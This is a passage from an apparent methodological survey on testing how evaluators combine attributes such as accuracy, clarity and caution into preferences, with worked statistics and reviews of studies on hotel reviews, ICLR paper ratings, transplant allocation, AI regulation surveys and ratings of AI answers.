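If three evaluators each rank three answers at random, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. A set of 100 answers can be split into 33 separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so at least one cycle appears more than 84% of the time. With 300 answers, the figure is above 99%.

An answer that beats every other by majority also becomes rare as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues show that, with three evaluators, the probability that such an answer exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers. With many evaluators, it is almost proportional to one over the number of answers.

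These results are weaker evidence against reward models than they might appear. One hundred answers contain 161,700 groups of three, and a single cycle among them means that no score can represent the preferences exactly. A score that got only that cycle wrong would still summarize the preferences very well. Real evaluators also agree far more than people who rank at random. More importantly for inferring composition rules, every evaluator in this model has a consistent ranking, so a cycle in pooled choices is not evidence that anyone compares answers attribute by attribute.

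### Keeping track of who chose

Recording who made each choice resolves much of the ambiguity. An evaluator who judges all three pairs in the opening cycle will give a consistent ranking if they look at one attribute, but will tend to produce the cycle if they count attributes.

Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. Suppose again that A beats B 70% of the time. Two different people then disagree 42% of the time, whatever the explanation. If everyone is equally noisy, one person asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time. If the population has a fixed split, that never happens. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general,

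$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The formula assumes that a person's second choice is independent of the first, given their stable views. People who remember their first choice and repeat it will look more settled than they are. Repeating questions also doesn't separate noise from indecision, so Saravanan and colleagues add a sample in which evaluators may decline to choose. They tested these methods only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous choices per question and up to 64 repeated pairs. A dataset in which one person judges each pair once can't support any of these estimates.

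Even repeated comparisons can't distinguish some composition rules. In the cycle example, an evaluator who picks an attribute at random each time contradicts themselves on 44% of repeated pairs, and so does one who counts attributes but errs a third of the time. Asking for a ranking of all three answers can help distinguish these evaluators, because the one who follows a single attribute at a time will give only the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, while the one who counts attributes could also give the other three.

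An analyst who assumes a weighted sum and logistic noise can estimate one person's weights from that person's choices alone, given enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this takes at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are features, and a known win rate for each comparison. Go and colleagues used 14 attributes, so the analyst would need at least 14 win rates per person, each estimated from repeated choices. Checking whether the person really combines attributes as a weighted sum would take more win rates.

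## How can a composition rule be tested?

Testing a composition rule requires data that could contradict it. High predictive accuracy isn't enough, because a weighted sum often predicts well even when evaluators judge the outputs in a quite different way.

### Why a good fit is not a test

Suppose an evaluator values each answer by the lower of its marks for accuracy and clarity, and all 25 combinations of marks from 1 to 5 are equally common. The lower mark is 1 for nine combinations, 2 for seven, 3 for five, 4 for three and 5 for one. Its mean is 55/25 = 2.2, and its variance is 155/25 − 2.2² = 1.36.

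Each mark has a variance of 2. As accuracy rises from 1 to 5, the average minimum goes 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, which gives a covariance of 1.00 between accuracy and the minimum. The best weight on accuracy is therefore 1.00/2 = 0.5, and by symmetry the best weight on clarity is the same. The two marks vary independently, so their contributions to the explained variance add:

$$0.5^2\times 2+0.5^2\times 2=1.00,\qquad \text{correlation}=\sqrt{1.00/1.36}=0.86.$$

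This weighted sum gives (5,1) and (3,3) the same value, 2.2, although the evaluator values them at 1 and 3 respectively. It does so despite a correlation of 0.86 with the evaluator's values, which many researchers would be happy with.

Pairwise accuracy looks even better. The evaluator has a preference in 230 of the 300 possible pairs. The sum gives the same winner in 200 of these, a tie in 20 and the wrong winner in 10. If coin flips settle the ties, the sum is right for about 91% of the 230 pairs.

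*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a more extreme case, in which experimenters gave ellipses a value of $ij+jk+ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term in this formula is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of the three properties had a correlation of 0.97 with it. According to Dawes, linear models work well whenever more of each attribute predicts a higher value regardless of the other attributes. The minimum, the product and many threshold rules roughly meet that condition.

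Good predictions don't confirm the weights either. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. In one study Dawes reviews, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures. Weighted sums fitted to these predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, while sums with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.51.

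This robustness is a strength for forecasting, which was Dawes's goal, but a problem for anyone trying to find out how people combine attributes. The psychologists Norman Anderson and James Shanteau raised this problem in *Weak Inference with Linear Models* (1977), arguing that a high correlation between a model's predictions and the data can hide serious errors in the model, and that a real test has to look for systematic deviations from the predictions.

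### Patterns in the order of preferences

David Krantz and Amos Tversky proposed a way to test composition rules in *Conjoint Measurement Analysis of Composition Rules in Psychology* (1971). They considered four ways to combine three factors: add them all, multiply them all, multiply one by the sum of the other two, or add one to the product of the other two. They worked out which independence and cancellation conditions each rule satisfies.

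With accuracy, clarity and caution as the factors, the procedure starts by fixing the level of caution and asking people to choose between a more accurate answer and a clearer one. It then repeats the choice at another level of caution, and does the same for the other two trade-offs. If all values are positive, a change in the winner is informative:

| Rule | Accuracy against clarity, as caution rises | Accuracy against caution, as clarity rises |
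|---|---|---|
| Sum or product of all three | Winner never changes | Winner never changes |
| Caution × (accuracy + clarity) | Winner never changes | Winner can change only to the more cautious answer |
| Accuracy × clarity + caution | Winner never changes | Winner can change only to the more accurate answer |
| Minimum of the three | A tie can become a preference | A tie can become a preference |

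Krantz and Tversky separate the two mixed rules with longer cancellation conditions, but it is enough to see which answer gains when clarity rises equally in both. With marks in the order accuracy, clarity, caution, the rule caution × (accuracy + clarity) gives (4,1,1) a score of 5 and (1,1,2) a score of 4. Raising clarity to 3 in both answers changes the scores to 7 and 8, so the more cautious answer now ranks higher. Under accuracy × clarity + caution, (2,1,1) scores 3 and (1,1,3) scores 4, but raising clarity to 3 changes the scores to 7 and 6, so the more accurate answer now ranks higher. These directions hold for any increasing functions applied to the marks, as long as the values stay positive.

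Rankings can distinguish a multiplicative rule from an additive one only if some factor can be zero or negative. For example, an evaluator might rank a true answer higher when it is clearly written but a false answer lower. Multiplying clarity by a negative value for accuracy could produce this reversal, but adding the two could not.

The weakness of these tests is that they assume evaluators choose without error. Suppose an evaluator adds the two marks with equal weights and flips a coin when the totals tie. The comparisons (1,2) against (2,1), (2,3) against (3,2) and (1,3) against (3,1) are all ties. If the evaluator makes each comparison once, two of the eight possible results violate double cancellation, so a perfectly additive evaluator fails this check a quarter of the time.

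Repeating the comparisons helps, but the analyst still has to decide how large a violation could arise by chance. The usual statistical tables don't apply because the condition is a set of inequalities, not an equation. A common Bayesian method first treats every combination of win rates as equally likely and calculates what share of them satisfies the condition. It then updates those probabilities using the observed choices and calculates the share again. The ratio of the second share to the first measures the evidence for the condition, compared with a model that allows any win rates.

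For the three comparisons above, the starting share is 75%. If the data raise it to 99%, the evidence for the condition is only 1.32 to 1. If they lower it to 1%, the evidence against the condition is 75 to 1. One success is therefore very weak evidence for a sum, although one failure can be strong evidence against it. Larger designs are harder to pass because a sum fits a smaller share of the possible orders when the scales are longer.

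Karabatsos (2004) applied a general Bayesian framework to 16 conditions, including transitivity and double cancellation, without having to restate each one in terms of probabilities. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2018) tests the whole series of cancellation conditions at once. The R Project distributes software for such tests.

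Krantz and Tversky held that testing order conditions directly generally distinguishes rules better than comparing how well the rules fit the data. But Emery and Barron (1979), in *Axiomatic and Numerical Conjoint Measurement*, generated artificial data from known three-factor rules and found that fitting methods identified the true rule more often than direct tests did. Predictive ability was a better guide than closeness of fit. The rule that adds a third factor to the product of the other two was the hardest to recover by any method.

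Order tests and model fitting can also disagree about the same person. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983), in *Conjoint Analysis*, compared them on additive rules and rules of the form $x(y+z)$, and got several conflicting diagnoses. They recommend using order tests to complement fitting, which seems right because the tests show where a rule fails and fitting shows how much the failure matters.

### Comparing rules on held-out data

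A more flexible rule always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a simpler rule it contains, so a fair comparison uses data that neither rule was fitted to. The simplest test is to fit a weighted sum, an additive rule with free curves and a rule with interactions to the same training data, then compare their errors on held-out data. The rule with the smallest error may still be wrong, because the true rule might not be among those tested.

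Kitch and Shah avoid having to list the alternatives. Their method fits a value to each combination of marks, requires only that a higher mark never lower the value, and pulls the values towards a weighted sum as strongly as the data justify. It works on overall ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

1. Put a random three quarters of the ratings in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
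2. Choose a penalty $\lambda$, and find the non-decreasing function $f$ and the weighted sum $g$ (with a constant) that together minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2,$$

   where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the marks and overall rating of answer $j$, and $X$ is the set of combinations in the training data.
3. Replace fitted values below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1. For a combination missing from the training data, take the midpoint of the range that its neighbours allow.
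4. Measure the squared error on the validation set.
5. Repeat for every penalty on a list, keep the one with the smallest validation error, and refit on all the data.

With $\lambda=0$, the method does not use the weighted sum. With $\lambda=\infty$, it is ordinary linear regression with non-negative weights, and it uses the fitted line for missing combinations too. Kitch and Shah tried 20 penalties: these two extremes and the powers of 2 from 1/512 to 256.

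They prove that if the true rule is a weighted sum, the method's error is at most a constant multiple of linear regression's. They also prove that under other rules, the method's error still shrinks to zero as data accumulate. In simulations with two criteria on five-point scales and a true rule based on the minimum, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the method's with 50 ratings and over 13 times the method's with 1,000.

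The drawback is that many attributes require a lot of data. For $d$ attributes, the guaranteed error falls roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of ratings. Halving it takes 8 times as many ratings with three attributes and 1,024 times as many with ten.

Pairwise choices have no overall rating to predict, but we can adapt the method by replacing the first term with the Bradley-Terry penalty:

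$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\sigma\big(f(x_j^{\text{chosen}})-f(x_j^{\text{rejected}})\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2.$$

Only differences in $f$ matter now, so we set its value at the lowest marks to 0 and drop the limits of 0 and 1. We still need to cap the values when $\lambda=0$, because an answer that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. All the answers to one prompt should go into the same part of the data, or the model could do well on the validation set by memorizing particular texts. To test additivity instead of linearity, we let $g$ be any additive rule.

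A finite penalty doesn't prove that the weighted sum is wrong. In Kitch and Shah's simulations, which included linear rules, about half the runs ended with an intermediate value. To turn the comparison into a test, an analyst can simulate many sets of choices from the best-fitting sum and run the whole procedure on each. If the flexible model rarely beats the sum by as much in the simulations as it does in the real data, that is evidence against the sum. A wrong link function could cause the same result, so the comparison should also include a sum with a flexible link function.

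Noise can make an important difference between rules look trivial. Suppose the squared error on held-out ratings is 0.050 for a weighted sum and 0.048 for a flexible rule, an improvement of 4%. If unpredictable variation accounts for 0.045 of each error, the part caused by using the wrong rule has fallen from 0.005 to 0.003, or by 40%. Kitch and Shah estimate the unpredictable part by finding the smallest error that any non-decreasing function could achieve on the test data. This probably underestimates the noise, since a function fitted to the test data also fits some of its noise.

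For choices, it also helps to collect pairs on which the rules disagree. The sum and the minimum predict opposite winners in only 10 of the 230 pairs above, so randomly chosen pairs mostly test predictions that both rules already get right.

Econometricians have a quicker check called RESET, which James Ramsey introduced in 1969. It adds powers of the fitted values to a linear regression and rejects linearity if they improve the predictions. As Kitch and Shah note, a rejection doesn't show what the right rule is. The test would also reject linearity if the right rule were the square of a sum, even though the square ranks answers in the same order as the sum.

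### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

In ordinary preference data, accurate answers also tend to be clear, so it is hard to tell what each attribute contributes. A factorial experiment removes this correlation by including every combination of the attributes. A writer can make four versions of one answer: accurate and clear, accurate but unclear, inaccurate but clear, and inaccurate and unclear.

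Suppose evaluators compare each version with a fixed reference answer. Let $D_1$ be the gain in win rate from clarity when the answer is accurate, and $D_2$ the gain when it is inaccurate. The main effect of clarity is $(D_1+D_2)/2$, and the interaction is $D_1-D_2$. If each version gets $n$ independent judgements with variance $\sigma^2$, both gains have a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{D_1+D_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D_1-D_2)=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

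The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many judgements as detecting the main effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

The table assumes win rates near 50%, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

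| What the experiment should detect | Gain from clarity if accurate | Gain if inaccurate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 10 points | 10 points | 10 points | 784 |
| Interaction as large as the main effect | 15 points | 5 points | 3,136 |
| Interaction half as large | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 12,544 |

All three rows have the same main effect, so main effects cannot be used to test additivity. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that random assignment lets a regression recover the average effect of each attribute even when attributes interact. This is convenient for researchers who only want averages, but the regression does not show when the additive rule is false.

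*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment with a suitable design, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Proposals that favoured safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The article's main results are averages like this one, which don't show whether people care more about safety when companies regulate themselves, but the same data could be used to find out.

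Researchers who analyse such data need to allow for each person making several choices, since those choices are not independent. They also shouldn't keep checking an ordinary significance test and stop when it succeeds. When Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment with no real effects and checked after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, they found a false effect in about 35% of runs. Their alternative is a running measure of evidence that has at most about a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is no effect, so researchers can stop whenever it reaches 20. The method covers interactions as well as main effects, which is useful when researchers don't know whether detecting an interaction will take 3,000 judgements or 12,000.

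Interactions in win rates can come from the scale alone, as earlier examples showed, so a safer test uses pairs that differ in only one attribute. For example, it can compare a clear answer with an unclear one, first when both are accurate and then when both are inaccurate. If the noise is constant, any additive rule predicts the same win rate in both cases, whatever the link function.

The main difficulty with factorial experiments is writing answers that differ only in the intended attributes. Simplifying an answer can remove a qualification that made it accurate, and adding a warning makes it longer. Some combinations are also strange, such as a detailed safety warning attached to dangerous advice. Evaluators may react to the strangeness, and their reaction would look like an interaction between the attributes.

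### Asking for reasons

Researchers can also ask people how they decide, which is the quickest way to discover rules that nobody thought to include in a model. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to decide who should get a kidney.

But people may not know how they decide, or may describe how they think they should decide. A formula can match someone's choices without describing their thinking. Dawes calls this a "paramorphic" representation, a term from the psychologist Paul Hoffman. An evaluator who reports using a threshold may therefore be right about their own thinking, even if a weighted sum predicts their choices.

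An interview is most useful when it leads to a prediction. If someone says they would never accept a factual error, we can offer them a very clear answer with a small error and a barely readable answer with no errors. If they choose the first, their stated rule is wrong, or at least has exceptions.

### Contaminated ratings and missing attributes

Most of these tests require ratings of how accurate, clear or cautious each answer is. Often the same person gives both these ratings and the overall judgement, and someone who likes an answer overall may rate it higher on every attribute. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920.

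A halo can make almost any rule look like a sum. Suppose again that an evaluator values answers by the minimum, but reports each mark as the average of the true mark and the overall value. An answer with true marks of (5,1) has an overall value of 1, so its reported marks are (3,1). Across all 25 answers, the sum of the reported marks now has a correlation of 0.97 with the true minimum, up from 0.86. The 10 wrong winners disappear, and only two ties remain. An analyst with these ratings would find almost no evidence against equal weights.

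The order of the questions can also affect the fit. Dawes compares studies in which couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. The difference between the two rates correlated 0.40 with marital happiness in one study and 0.81 in another. Dawes suggests that the second figure may be higher because those couples rated their happiness after keeping the records. If so, the records influenced the overall judgement. This is the reverse of a halo, but it would inflate the fit in the same way.

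The best protection is to have one group of people mark the attributes and another make the choices, with each rater in the first group marking only one attribute. A fact-checker with a reliable source is better still for marking accuracy.

Conversely, a missing attribute can make a sum look like a different rule. Suppose an evaluator gives one point each for accuracy, clarity and cited sources, but the analyst doesn't record sources. If all the answers that are both accurate and clear cite sources, and no others do, the totals are 0 for neither quality, 1 for either alone and 3 for both. Clarity then seems to add twice as much to an accurate answer as to an inaccurate one, although the evaluator is just adding points. Randomizing which answers cite sources, or keeping sources the same in every version, removes the false interaction.

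### A test for accuracy, clarity and caution

A researcher could combine these methods to test how people judge a chatbot's answers to everyday medical questions. The answers would vary in accuracy, clarity and warnings, with three levels of each. An answer would contain a serious factual error, a minor one or none. Its writing would be confusing, passable or plain. It would give no warning, a general one, or a specific one that explains when to see a doctor. Combining these levels gives 27 versions of each answer, so for 40 questions a language model would have to write 1,080 texts of similar length. Clinicians would check the facts.

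Before the main study, separate raters mark each text on one attribute only. If rewriting a text for clarity also changes its marks for accuracy or caution, the researcher rewrites it again or drops the question. The researcher then runs a small pilot to find pairs that split people about evenly, such as an accurate but confusing answer against a clear one with a minor error, because the winner of these pairs is most likely to change.

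The main study tests three trade-offs (accuracy against clarity, accuracy against caution, and clarity against caution), each with the third attribute at its lowest and at its highest level, which makes six conditions. In each condition, about 263 independent choices give a 90% chance of showing that a true win rate of 60% differs from 50%. If each person makes four choices per condition, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed rises by 30% to 342. In that case, 86 people making 24 choices each would be enough.

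Suppose the accurate answer beats the cautious one 60% of the time when both are confusing, but 40% of the time when both are plain. No additive rule allows the winner to change, and the direction of the change fits caution × (accuracy + clarity). A change from 60% to 75% would be much weaker evidence against an additive rule, because people might find plain answers easier to judge.

When choices are pooled across people, even a change in which answer wins can mislead, because it can happen without anyone changing their preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer the accurate answer with log-odds of 0.5, and the rest prefer the cautious one with log-odds of 1.5. The accurate answer wins 45% of the time. If plain writing multiplied everyone's log-odds by four, it would win 53% of the time. To test for changes within individuals, 20 of the participants should return and make 25 choices in each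 condition, or 150 per person, with different questions each time so that they can't repeat choices from memory. That is enough to detect a person whose rate of choosing one answer falls from 80% to 20%, but not a much smaller change.

Even if no winner changes, smaller departures from a sum are possible. To check for them, the researcher can fit the rival rules to 30 of the questions, using the penalised method with an additive rule as the target, and compare their predictions on the other 10. The researcher shouldn't build in the assumption that more caution is always better, since people may dislike a third warning about a headache. The researcher should write down in advance which results would count against each rule.

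The researcher interviews the 20 returning participants last, so that the interviews can't influence their choices, and asks how they decided. The researcher then turns each stated rule into pairs for which the rule and that person's best-fitting sum predict different choices, and invites the person back to choose.

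## What have tests of the composition rule found?

A weighted sum of people's marks on separate criteria predicts their overall ratings of hotels and scientific papers less well than a more flexible rule does. People who explain how they would allocate kidneys describe thresholds and interactions that don't fit a weighted sum. But a weighted sum predicted choices about heart transplant policy fairly well, and interactions between attributes were small in a large survey on AI regulation. The evidence about AI answers is much weaker, because the main studies assumed a rule and estimated its weights.

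### Hotels

Travellers on Tripadvisor give a hotel one to five stars overall and on six criteria: value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah fitted their penalised method and a weighted sum to 80% of the reviews in each of four datasets, then measured the squared error of each method on the remaining 20%. One dataset contains 332,349 reviews from 2019. The other three each cover one type of trip from 2014 to 2019.

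| Reviews | Prediction error, weighted sum | Prediction error, flexible rule | Part due to the rule, weighted sum | Part due to the rule, flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The last two columns subtract Kitch and Shah's estimate of the noise, which is 0.204 for all travellers. The flexible rule reduces the error by 0.028, which is about 11% of the total error but more than two thirds of the error due to the rule. Measured in stars, the typical prediction error falls only from 0.49 to 0.47, while the typical error due to the rule falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

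The true proportional improvement is probably larger, because the noise estimate is likely too low. If the noise were 0.210, the error due to the rule would fall from 0.035 to 0.007, a reduction of 80%.

Kitch and Shah also plotted how the fitted rating changes with service, location or value when all the other criteria have three stars. The curves flatten as the marks rise. Going from one star to two changes the rating most for service, and going from four to five barely changes it for any of the three. One terrible aspect can therefore sharply lower the rating of an otherwise average stay, while an excellent one raises it only a little.

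An additive rule with free curves can represent this pattern, but a weighted sum cannot. The table compares a weighted sum with a rule that allows both curves and interactions, so it doesn't show whether curves alone would have closed the gap.

Differences between travellers are less likely to explain the result. If each traveller used a weighted sum, and their weights were unrelated to the marks they gave, the average overall rating would still be a weighted sum of the marks. This makes pooled ratings easier to interpret than pooled choices.

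### Scientific papers

Kitch and Shah ran a more direct test on 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. Each review has marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Among the penalties they tried, the one that forced the rule to be a weighted sum gave the largest error on held-out reviews, and cross-validation selected a model with no penalty.

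The criteria also interacted strongly. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the marks on the other two were 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

This is good evidence against a weighted sum as a formula for the ratings. It is weaker evidence about how reviewers rank papers, because an increasing transformation of the ratings would preserve the ranking and might remove the interaction. Suppose a reviewer adds the three marks, and the overall rating rises by 0.4 for each point of the total up to 8 and by 1.2 for each point after that. One more point on a criterion then adds 0.4 when the other marks are low and 1.1 when they are high, averaged equally over all combinations of marks. This almost matches the real figures, even though the reviewer ranks papers by a simple sum. Reviewers may well use the scale this way, since they have little reason to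 distinguish a bad paper from a terrible one if the conference will reject both.

Each reviewer gives both the marks and the overall rating, which could also affect the result. A halo effect tends to make a rule look more like a sum, so it is unlikely to have caused the interaction. But some reviewers may decide on the rating first and then choose marks to justify it. The fitted function would then describe how they justify their ratings rather than how they reach them.

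The function also describes reviewers as a group, and individual ratings differ from it by 0.9 points on average. Rounding explains some of this difference, because a reviewer who followed the function exactly would have to pick an even number. If the function's values were spread evenly between the even numbers, rounding alone would produce an average difference of 0.5 points. The rest could come from noise, considerations outside the three criteria, or reviewers who combine the criteria differently.

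To see how much these differences matter for authors, Kitch and Shah imagined a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. They estimate that replacing each rating with the one the function predicts from the reviewer's own marks would change 16% of the decisions.

### Language models as reviewers

Kitch and Shah applied the same method to reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with about 27,800 reviews each from people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are now old, and they judged papers rather than AI answers, but the results show that AI judges can differ from people in how they combine criteria into a rating.

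The comparison plots the overall rating against the presentation mark, first with soundness and contribution both at 2 and then both at 3. For human reviewers, both lines are nearly straight. For GPT-4o, the line flattens as presentation improves when the other two marks are 2, and steepens when they are 3. Llama's reviews show a milder version of this pattern.

If GPT-4o's ratings followed an additive rule, both lines would have the same shape. Again, a transformation could explain the difference, since a model that adds its marks would produce these curves if its overall rating rose quickly at both ends of the scale and slowly in the middle. Kitch and Shah also caution that GPT-4o used a narrow range of marks, so the curves are based on few points.

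GPT-4o was much more consistent than the human reviewers. The best-fitting non-decreasing function of the marks left an error of 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for the human reviewers. For the same marks, GPT-4o's fitted ratings typically differed from the human ones by about 1 point on a 1-to-10 scale, and Llama's by about 2.3 points. These gaps may partly reflect some reviewers rating every paper higher than others do, which doesn't affect how they rank the papers.

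### Who should get a kidney?

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then made three choices between two patients and explained each one. The patient profiles listed expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

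Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear steps. Many also described interactions, priorities or ways of ignoring small differences, which have different implications for the composition rule.

| What some participants described | What kind of rule could represent it |
|---|---|
| Having two dependents counts the same as having one | An additive rule whose curve for dependents is flat above one |
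| Time on the waiting list matters only from about five years | An additive rule whose curve is flat up to that point |
| Dependents matter only if they, or the patient, are young | A rule with an interaction between age and dependents |
| A two-year gap on the waiting list is too small to count | A comparison of the two patients, which a single score may be unable to represent |
| The patient who is ahead on a feature gets a point for it | A comparison of the two patients, which a single score may be unable to represent |

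Keswani and colleagues argue too broadly that thresholds violate the additivity that linear models assume. The first two rows of the table fit an additive rule, though not a weighted sum of the raw numbers. The interaction between age and dependents is stronger evidence against additivity.

One participant put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This is Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, which can produce cycles. Four participants gave patients points for favourable features when a decision was hard. One of these four gave points to whichever patient was ahead on each feature, which differs from a weighted sum and can also produce cycles when there are three or more graded features.

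Keswani and colleagues asked participants how well five descriptions matched their thinking, including going with their gut, following if-then rules and adding up weighted features. Most participants gave the highest scores to if-then rules and weighted features, and many picked weighted features as the best match. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

Each participant made only three choices, too few to check these accounts against. Some participants also described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided, and four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. The interviews are good evidence that people use many different rules, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a weighted sum would predict the wrong choice.

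### Which heart transplant policy is best?

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested predictions. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of different transplant policies. For example, one policy might produce 10.4 extra years of life per donor heart, while another might produce 9.7 but give more transplants to disadvantaged patients. Each policy had six such results, including survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel.

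An algorithm chose about 40 questions per person and used the answers to estimate the weights in a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues assumed this rule partly because, as they prove, finding the best policy for people with arbitrary non-decreasing preferences can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Each person then answered ten more questions about randomly generated pairs. The fitted weighted sum matched 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the pairs that people called too close to decide. The figure rises to 93.6% if predictions also count as correct when the sum scores the rejected policy higher by no more than 0.1. Under this looser standard, mistakes about close pairs count as correct whether noise or a wrong rule caused them.

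Thirteen people had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and each person's earlier answers, and the models then predicted the remaining choices. A language model could in principle apply a threshold or a priority that a person had described. The table gives the results for the strongest of the three, gpt-6-luna, on the 130 choices these people made.

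| Predictor | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 107 of 130 | 82.3% |
| Language model with choices and explanations | 95 of 130 | 73.1% |
| Language model that also received the fitted weights | 103 of 130 | 79.2% |
| Weighted sum for clear cases, language model for close ones | 101 of 130 | 77.7% |

Zilberstein and colleagues reasonably conclude that these results support linear utilities as a predictive model in this setting, but the support for linearity itself is modest. The best language model was only four choices behind, and a language model may predict badly for reasons unrelated to the composition rule. An additive rule with a freely fitted curve for each attribute, or a weighted sum with a few interaction terms, would be a more informative comparison.

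An accuracy of 80% is also compatible with many rules. The evaluator in the earlier example uses the minimum and never makes a mistake, yet an equally weighted sum predicts 91% of their choices. Repeating some of the ten questions would help show how many of the wrong predictions come from people's inconsistency.

The results may differ from those of the kidney interviews partly because people were judging population-wide averages rather than individual patients. Someone who thinks one dependent is as good a reason as two has no obvious way to apply that threshold to a population-wide transplant rate. Straight lines may therefore approximate judgments about averages better than judgments about individual patients.

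### Rules for AI

The strongest evidence for additivity comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, whose survey on AI regulation has a factorial design and a very large sample. Each participant chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether the effects of safety, government control and international rules depend on one another.

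| Interaction | Estimate, in percentage points | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and government control | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| Safety and international rules | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.541 |
| Government control and international rules | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.347 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, and all are small compared with the 12 points that a proposal gains by favouring safety over innovation. An additive rule therefore predicts average support for these proposals well.

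But government control and international rules each add only about 3 points, so the interactions are not clearly small compared with those effects. The estimate in the first row implies that government control adds about 3.7 points to a safety proposal and 2.4 to an innovation proposal. The 95% confidence interval for that interaction runs from about −0.3 to 2.9 points, so even 128,151 choices are too few to rule out an interaction nearly as large as the effect of government control.

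When Lundgren and Tallberg also allowed all three attributes to interact, the interaction between safety and government control became significant for national rules, at 2.3 points (p = 0.027), but was only 0.4 points for international rules. The difference between these two estimates is not significant, and a p-value of 0.027 is unremarkable in a model with four interaction terms. Lundgren and Tallberg reasonably treat the additive rule as a good approximation.

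This result may not apply to judgements of AI answers. Each attribute had only two versions, and neither resembled a serious factual error, which might make an evaluator ignore everything else. Averages can also hide interactions that differ between people. If some participants cared about government control only for safety proposals, and equally many cared about it only for innovation proposals, their opposite interactions would cancel out in the average.

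### AI answers

Much of the work on what people reward in AI answers uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants rated how important seven attributes of an AI answer, such as factuality, safety and creativity, were to them. They then held several conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. They calculated 12 features from the text of each answer and estimated weights for them with the formula

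$$\text{rating}=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_{12}x_{12}+\text{adjustments}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the answer's level of feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's weight. The adjustments account for the conversation, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The weights are estimated from the data, but the weighted-sum form is assumed.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.6 more points, all else equal. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Phrases that express caution made almost no difference.

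These weights may not measure what people care about, because the text features are poor proxies for the attributes people perceive. For example, the number of cautious phrases had almost no relation to how safe an answer seemed. Longer answers seemed more factual, so part of the weight on length may reflect a preference for information.

The choice of measure also affected whether Chen and colleagues found that people who say an attribute matters reward it more. The average relationship was close to zero (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08) when they measured attributes by text features, but clearly positive (0.93 points) when they used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer.

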